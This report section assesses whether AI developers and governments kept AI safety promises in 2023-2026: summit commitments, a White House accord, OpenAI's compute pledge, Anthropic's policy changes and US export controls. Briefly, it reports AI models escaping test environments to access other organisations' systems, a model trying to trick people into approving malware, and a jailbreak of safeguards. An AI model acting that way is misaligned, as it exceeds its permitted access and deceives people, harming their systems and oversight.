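Companies were slow to give governments access to their models. In the spring of 2024, several leading developers had still not let Britain's institute test their models before release. Anthropic gave it early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August, and later in the year the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

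Because of those agreements, Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic a point for sharing non-public information with a government. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing safety information, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the American institute.

The tests are still the best evidence that a promise to governments changed what companies do. A government knows whether it received a model, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's account. It is harder to tell whether the tests changed any release decisions or led a company to spend more on fixing what the testers found.

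Early access also remained voluntary in the United States. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government see their models early. According to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. More than two and a half years after Bletchley, the government was still asking for access that several of the largest American developers had already agreed to in principle.

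### The Seoul commitments

Companies came closest to making promises about safety budgets in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess the severe risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

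The companies also promised to keep investing in their ability to do all this, including assessing risks and checking whether their precautions worked, and to assign sufficient resources to the work. Nobody defined "sufficient", so each company could decide for itself whether it had kept the promise.

The thresholds could have had more effect on spending than the promise to invest. A company with a strict threshold would have to pay for whatever precautions the model needed, or stop. In this way the commitments resembled a safety standard, except that each company chose how strict its standard was and could change it later, as several did.

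Each company was supposed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The number of signatories had grown to 20 by then. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that new signatories were added on 7 February, three days before the summit opened.

No official body announced who had met the deadline, but the evaluator METR kept its own list. An early 2025 version, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names 11 signatories with a published framework, including all five frontier developers discussed most in earlier sections. Seven had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

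The result depends a little on how strictly one counts. It is 13 of 20 companies if IBM and Samsung get credit, 11 if they don't, and 10 if xAI is also excluded because its document was a draft. METR also warns that it does not necessarily endorse the frameworks it lists.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so at most eight of the 11 companies wrote one because of the promise. That is still a substantial effect for a voluntary promise, particularly since the eight include Meta and xAI.

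Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, bringing the total to at least 12. Counts from 2026 onwards are a weaker test of voluntary promises, because California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework.

A published framework doesn't show that a company spent more on safety. One developer could write a framework in a few weeks by describing tests it had already run. Another might have hired a team and bought compute to run new tests, and both would appear the same way on METR's list.

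### The September 2026 accord

President Trump signed the accord, also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) on 29 September 2026. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step but says that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

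The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agreed to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
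3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The companies had recent reasons to include that clause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models escaped a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

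The companies also agreed to meet and develop common safety standards. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

In early October, Trump announced a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. The group had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on the first dates. The middle column of this table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

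| Deadline | What each company will do | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people it has |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whom to hire, how much to pay and when the audit ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | How soon the full controls will be ready |
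| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether to publish anything about it |

The word "aim" makes the last item weaker than the others, because a company whose committee had not met by February could say that it had tried. Reuters quotes the word from the White House statement, which uses firmer language for the internal standards.

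### What the accord fixes

The accord meets some of the recommendations that Wang and colleagues made. It calls for every company to have an outside auditor, whereas the 2023 commitments had no system for checking compliance. Several of its promises also have December deadlines, so on 1 January it will be possible to check whether each company has an auditor.

The 2023 promises committed companies to red-teaming before major public releases, while the accord also requires controls during training. It has six signatories, most of which train frontier models, so it avoids some of the mismatch that came from giving 16 very different companies the same duties.

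But the accord does much less to let the public check the results. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a public report. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. The board committee may also have limited power over the person it is supposed to oversee. At Meta, for instance, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can decide who sits on the board.

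The accord also leaves government testers out of its four layers, so it does not strengthen the promise of early access made at Bletchley. The auditor's job is to check whether a company's controls work as intended, not whether the model itself is dangerous. Microsoft and Amazon signed both the 2023 and Seoul commitments but did not sign this accord.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking a promise, though American consumer law might sometimes provide one. A company that publicly promises something and doesn't do it may be deceiving its customers, which would let the Federal Trade Commission act. The December dates make this more plausible, because it is much easier to prove that a company has no auditor than that its controls aren't "robust". The remedy would still be slow, because the commission can usually fine a company for deception only after the company has broken an earlier order.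 It also wouldn't apply to a company that hired a lenient auditor on time, since that company would not have deceived anyone.

The Super Intelligence Force could put pressure on the companies more quickly by publishing which ones had met each deadline. It already has to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If that period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, the report is due around 1 February, a day after the companies' last deadline.

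### What would show that spending changed

The accord will almost certainly cause a little new spending, because companies without an outside auditor will have to pay for one. The amount could be tiny, because the accord would let a company buy a brief $1 million review instead of a contract like Anthropic's with Accenture.

AP notes that companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised to, before it was signed. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators and OpenAI's expanded monitoring both predate it, so neither company can fairly attribute that spending to the accord. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will probably be a better test of whether the accord makes companies do something new.

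To show that a promise raised spending, a company would need figures from before and after the promise, calculated in the same way. Total safety spending alone would not be enough, because these companies are growing quickly. Suppose a developer's research compute grows from 100 units to 250 and its safety compute grows from 6 units to 15. Safety compute is then two and a half times as large but still 6% of research compute, and the developer might have bought the extra 9 units without any promise.

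A larger safety share would be better evidence, though an accident or a new law could also explain it. Comparing the signatories with companies that made no promise would help separate these causes. This was nearly impossible for the earlier promises, because almost every leading American developer signed them. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so a rough comparison is now possible. If the signatories' average safety share rose from 6% to 10% over the next year while the share at Microsoft and Amazon rose from 6% to 8%, the accord might explain two of the four percentage points. This would only be suggestive, because two companies are a very small comparison group and both differ from the signatories in other ways.

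Companies would also have to publish a starting point. Only Anthropic has done so, with an estimate for one week in July 2026, and it could repeat the calculation for several weeks in 2027 using the same definitions. The others could reconstruct their 2026 shares from records of which jobs ran on their chips, if they have kept those records.

Internal documents could provide more direct evidence. For example, an approved budget request for 40 more safety staff to meet the accord's standards would link the money to the promise, which no public percentage can do. The board committees due to meet in January could ask for these documents and for quarterly figures on safety staff, compute and outside audits since mid-2026. The auditor could then check that the new spending was real and that the company had not moved existing staff into a team with a new name.

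## Have companies kept the promises they set themselves?

None of the promises to governments named an amount of compute. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged one on its own initiative while setting up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. It promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

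### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's pledge to give 20% of its compute to alignment research was smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute the company had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 400 units three years later, alignment research with the use of 20 units throughout would have 5% of the later total. If OpenAI instead spread the 20 units evenly over the pledge's four years, alignment research would get 5 units a year, or little more than 1% of that total.

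OpenAI never told the team which of these it meant. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), it could even have meant 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The four years end in July 2027, so in theory OpenAI could still keep the promise. It could also count work done elsewhere in the company, because the announcement said many teams would contribute.

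Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and between budgets researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team of about 25 still published some research, but the shortage of compute held up its more ambitious ideas.

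Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned that May and wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another source said the problem had existed from the start. If the five are right, the pledge depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company.

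OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and said the company had to "keep elevating our safety work", with more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because former staff could lose their shares for criticising the company. But Leike's public statement supports their account, and OpenAI offered no figures to contradict it.

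OpenAI may since have exceeded the amount it originally promised. The company says it moved at least 5% of its compute to safety in 2026. In the example above, 5% of 400 units would supply all 20 promised units at once. But that compute went to safety in general, possibly including monitoring, and it came more than two years after the alignment team closed.

### Promises to stop

A promise to stop development can cost a company far more than a promise to fund research. Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required, and that the company committed to pause if it could not meet them. The 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promised that Anthropic would not train or release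 a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The introduction to the July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the company aims to "make sure that the benefits of our models exceed their costs". The new wording lets the risk grow as long as the benefits grow faster, whereas the old wording compared the risk with a limit. The FRONTIER Act's test has the same weakness as the new wording. In exchange, Anthropic promised public roadmaps, regular risk reports and more outside review. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company also separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

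Anthropic gave competition as its reason for loosening its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The person who led the rewrite defended it in an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing partly that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The same person conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay said that Anthropic employees had more than a dozen times described the policy as binding.

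The person who led the rewrite had been pushing for the change for about a year, so that effort was probably under way when Anthropic reissued the old promise in May 2025. People who relied on the promise had no way of knowing about that effort. Anthropic also changes the policy more often now. It published four versions in the first two and a half years and five between February and July 2026.

California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, but Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with that law. AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin says this second framework contains nothing binding on the models Anthropic uses internally (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The promises the state can enforce are therefore weaker than the ones Anthropic makes voluntarily. Amodei defended both the separate document and the dropped pledge as necessary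 for flexibility.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that three other developers have also retreated from their promises. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework says the company might change its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the release had changed the risks, and it would publicly announce any change to its requirements.

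Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included pausing development or deployment if safeguards were not ready. The index concludes that the company has effectively voided this commitment. Its 2025 framework says that its precautions will protect society only if all relevant developers take similar ones, and that whether the company adopts them may depend on what others do. Meta said in February 2025 that it would stop developing a model that reached its highest risk level, but the index reports that Meta has also backslid.

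These conditions make some sense, since a company that stops alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival. But if four developers each promise to pause if the other three do, all four can carry on without breaking their promises.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies based on public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then across the areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

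| Company | Score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The index gives OpenAI an overall grade of C in its table but C+ in its text. The C is probably right, because the other scores are all rounded down. Anthropic's 2.66, for instance, is nearly a B- but counts as a C+.

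Anthropic got the best grade for its safety framework, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers rewarded the framework for its detail, clear definitions and threat models. A company can improve such a document while removing its most expensive promise, so the grade is weak evidence of whether the company will keep its word.

The institute acknowledges that it relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies told it. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area, and the individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Two indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute, by answering its survey or endorsing the 2025 statement against superintelligence that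 it organised. None of the 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget.

The index covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI paused training and Anthropic delayed its next model. Both companies might well do better in an index compiled today.

### The costly steps of 2026

Anthropic held back its model Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities, from February to June. Amodei later said this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. Anthropic began the delay in the same month that it dropped its pledge to pause. Meta made a similar choice when it delayed Muse, as described earlier.

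Constantin reports that the Hugging Face attack and internal tests on 7 August led to OpenAI's two-week pause that month. After the tests, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its own framework. This is the best case so far of a company's own threshold slowing its development, and OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic was saying that it saw no need to. But the attack had already embarrassed OpenAI, which would have had to do something even without a framework.

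On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

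Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.

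The staff moves are the clearest increase in safety spending. A hundred people are only about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but at the $2 million a year in pay and compute assumed earlier for each safety researcher, they would cost about $200 million a year. That is close to the lowest estimate of what Anthropic spends on safety compute. The actual cost could be much lower, because many of them will work on security or monitoring and may need less compute.

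#### How much time did Anthropic's delay buy?

In the AI Futures Project's model, a six-week delay in training delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. Anthropic's other research, including research into better ways of training models, continues during the delay.

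The 14-day wait could matter more because it would apply to every new frontier model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model and estimate a 37-day delay for superintelligence. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

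All these figures come from one family of models, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also measure only time. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could have been worthwhile even if it barely changed when dangerous capabilities arrive.

#### Did the delay really happen?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Anthropic's October prospectus is some evidence against this. The company wrote there that it had chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement to investors would expose it to lawsuits. The prospectus is weaker evidence about how much the delay cost.

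The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the announcement doesn't establish that investors saw little cost in the delay. A major index was adding the company that day, so funds that follow the index had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

### Why some promises last longer than others

| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 20% of its 2023 compute for alignment | No, there was no schedule or public account | Far short when the team closed in 2024 |
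| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are inadequate | Partly, through its published tests | Replaced in February 2026 |
| Several companies: no military use | Yes, once contracts became known | Reversed between 2024 and 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: employee-like access for evaluators | Yes, by the evaluators | Partly kept |
| Anthropic: 14-day wait | Only with access to internal systems | Too early to judge |

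A measurable promise is easier to enforce, but a number helps little when nobody has agreed how to calculate it, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge. Companies can also abandon very clear promises. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed course.

Anthropic did hold to two narrower limits, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a Pentagon contract over them. Amodei later admitted he did not know how the military had used the company's model in one deadly strike, but maintained that the use had not crossed those limits. A developer may be unable to check whether a promise about what its customers do is being kept.

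Whether companies keep a promise depends more on its cost than on its clarity. They have mostly kept promises to publish documents, which cost little, but have tended to revise expensive promises, usually before they had to act on them. They have partly kept promises about embedded evaluators, and thezvi attributes the gaps in the evaluators' access to the expense and annoyance of protecting trade secrets.

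Outside checks have mostly come too late to prevent a broken promise. The public learned that OpenAI had refused its team compute only after the team was gone. An evaluator with access to compute records could have raised the problem after the first quarterly budget, though it would still have needed permission to publish. Internal checks are weak too. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, according to the index, and the reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

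Rivals' behaviour explains less of what companies do than the companies suggest. Anthropic's prospectus convinced thezvi that the company would not slow the frontier on its own, yet Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks without an agreement. OpenAI had stopped some of its training in August, also without an agreement. A leading developer can evidently tolerate a pause of a few weeks. It is still unknown whether one would accept a six-month pause, or stop while it was behind.

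The steps of 2026 were also decided at the time, and only OpenAI's pause was closely tied to a threshold set in advance. Companies have been more willing to make sacrifices their leaders thought necessary than to keep expensive promises after their leaders had changed their minds. Anthropic's remaining promise to stop also depends on what its leaders believe. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but only the people who would have to admit they were wrong can trigger that promise. He doesn't ask the public to rely on it, and writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

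### What would improve or worsen the record

Anthropic's delay will provide new evidence within weeks. METR has reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff for a study of how fast the company is progressing. With similar access, METR could establish when pretraining started and whether the model's security and alignment met the new standard before then. If Anthropic extended the delay beyond January because it had failed its own standard, that would be better evidence that it keeps its promises than a start on schedule.

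Checking whether Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait will require looking at what each new model did in its first two weeks. If most of that work was counted as safety research, an evaluator should review a sample, because the exemption gives Anthropic a reason to label other work as safety research. Judging the staff moves will require counting how many people work on safety and on capabilities a year from now. If Anthropic replaced the 100 people it moved with new hires, safety would still have gained 100 staff, but capabilities research would have lost only experience.

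By July 2027, OpenAI could settle the oldest question, which is whether it kept its compute pledge. It knows how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and could publish how much it has since given to alignment research, with an auditor checking what it counted as alignment research. If the total came to at least 20% of the compute secured in July 2023, OpenAI would have met the pledge as worded, though it would not have kept its promise of a well-funded team in 2023 and 2024.

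The most persuasive evidence that companies keep their promises would be a case in which one reached a threshold it had published long before, stopped for months while a rival pulled ahead, and left the threshold unchanged. If a company raised the threshold shortly before its next model reached it, there would be little reason to treat such thresholds as promises.

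## Have governments and international bodies decided well so far?

No government or international body has yet decided how much a developer should spend on safety. Their record on related decisions, such as whether a company may release a model, is mixed. Britain has built a team that finds dangerous flaws in frontier models but can't make companies hand the models over. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw two models in a single evening. It had no published rules for doing so and apparently made little use of its own experts. International summits came to focus less on safety while models became more dangerous.

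### What public testers can find out

The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can understand frontier models. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May that the institute's roughly 100 staff had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Developers take the results seriously, and their reports on Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

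The AI Security Institute's research can also inform policy. The institute estimates on its website that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. A government that restricts a closed model because of its hacking abilities may therefore gain only about half a year before a similar model is freely available.

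Government testers make mistakes too. In one of the institute's hacking tests, Mythos 5 had internet access and tried to trick real people into approving malware in real open-source software. According to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, the institute said it had not anticipated behaviour of that extent and severity. Companies' tests have gone wrong in similar ways, so having a government run a test doesn't by itself make it safer.

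A developer still has far more people and better access. Anthropic is moving about as many staff into safety and security as the institute employs. Its researchers can study a model throughout training, but outside testers often see it only shortly before release, which is too late to prevent an accident during development, like the Hugging Face attack.

British access to new models also depends on the US government. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The institute said in a letter that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon,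 but did not name them all. Britain could make access a legal condition of selling a model there. This would work on a reluctant developer, but a developer whose own government told it to withhold a model might not launch it in Britain.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But it has less than a third of the British institute's staff and about a sixth of its funding. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

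The next director resigned after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent leader. Two former officials said the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people hope this arrangement will bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also make an unwelcome finding easier to suppress.

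More money would solve part of the problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre needs resources to recruit experts who could earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. But a larger budget would not have kept Burns in his job or let the centre publish its work. Congress would have to write the centre's duties into law, including a duty to publish.

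### Two interventions in one month

Federal policy has changed direction twice. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department said it would scrap Biden's export controls on AI, arguing that they would have stifled innovation. Then Mythos showed how well a model could find software vulnerabilities. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 kept early government access to new models voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, but by the end of June the government had held up models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

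| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for access by any foreign national | Asked OpenAI to start with about 20 approved companies |
| Legal basis | Export control law | None; officially a request |
| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| End | Controls lifted on 30 June | General release on 9 July |

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the order arrived. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is for general use. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

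The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the method unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic disputes this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that the researchers had obtained code that exploited one vulnerability and that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic also says the federal centre's testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them. A published assessment from the centre could have helped outsiders decide whom to believe.

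The legal basis was new as well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. It had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also concluded in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

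Unlike the voluntary promises, the order clearly led Anthropic to put more resources into safety. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. It also promised government testers dedicated staff and a "significant compute allocation", without saying how much. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, some of this effort went into a minor problem. The government was able to make a company act quickly, but it isn't clear that the government chose the right problem to fix.

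OpenAI's delay was less disruptive. The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Altman later said that it made "many changes" after discussions with them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He had told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". If that is true, OpenAI could have ignored the request, though few companies would have risked doing so two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

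Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, calls this a licensing regime without defined standards, but thinks it is good that the government acted at all. That seems fair, since waiting for perfect rules would also have been a decision. It is more worrying that the government's experts had so little influence. The federal centre seems to have tested Fable days before the order, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A law could fix much of this by stating who decides, on what evidence and how a company can appeal, though a new administration could still want something different.

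### A framework nobody outside can read

The June order also required officials to set out how the voluntary reviews would work. They finished by the 1 August deadline but have not published the framework. Press reports summarised by Transformer suggest that it covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" without clearly defining either. It reportedly exempted open-weight models at first, though the administration was soon considering whether to include them.

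The framework also encourages companies to wait until a model is nearly ready for release before sharing it. Once a company shares a model, its staff reportedly can't use it, so they may keep working with an earlier, less safe version. The framework therefore gives little protection against accidents inside a company.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the White House's framework for reviewing AI models before release in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. On 30 October the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The White House had argued that national security tests could contain classified information. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations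 Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that a spokesperson also told reporters the White House would not necessarily broadcast unclassified material.

It makes sense for the White House to keep its tests for AI models secret, because a developer could train its model to pass them. It is much harder to justify hiding who must take part and what happens afterwards. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say which companies participated. A company outside the White House briefings can't plan its safety budget around a standard it hasn't seen. The administration could correct this in a day at almost no cost.

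### Congress and the president's veto

On 14 September, after several AI leaders had called for a slower pace, Trump said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

In 2026, senators from both parties were negotiating a law, including the Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They discussed a "duty of care", which would require developers to take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors, according to Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). How much the duty would add to safety spending would depend on the meaning of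 "reasonable", which Reuters could not determine.

People familiar with the talks saw the bill as the only realistic chance of a safety law before the November elections (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Congress did not pass such a law in time. Wiblin reports that Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress. If they all backed a strict law, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

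Wiblin thinks the first is probably possible but the second would take another shocking incident. In the meantime, Congress could put money for the federal centre into a bill that is hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. But more staff or better evidence might not change the president's mind. Such deadlock is a drawback of leaving the decision to elected governments, and this one could last until the next presidential election.

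### Promises in Europe and Britain

The European Union has largely kept to its timetable for frontier developers. Its Code of Practice came out about ten weeks late, but companies' duties and the Commission's enforcement powers both began on schedule. Transformer reported in August 2026 that enforcement had begun. The four months since then are too short for a contested case to finish, so it is not yet known whether the Commission is willing to fine a large American developer.

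Other parts of the AI Act have fallen behind schedule. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by up to 16 months. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Legislators had set the dates before anyone knew how long the standards would take to write. Better planning and more technical staff could have reduced this mistake.

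Britain's Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models in its 2024 election manifesto. It won the election, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that more than two years later the AI Security Institute still had no legal power to make companies share models. Like the companies, the government had funded research and testing but postponed the promise most likely to cause conflict.

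### How the summits moved away from safety

At the Seoul summit in 2024, more than two dozen governments agreed to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They had no common thresholds by then, although more than half of the companies with the same deadline for their safety frameworks met it.

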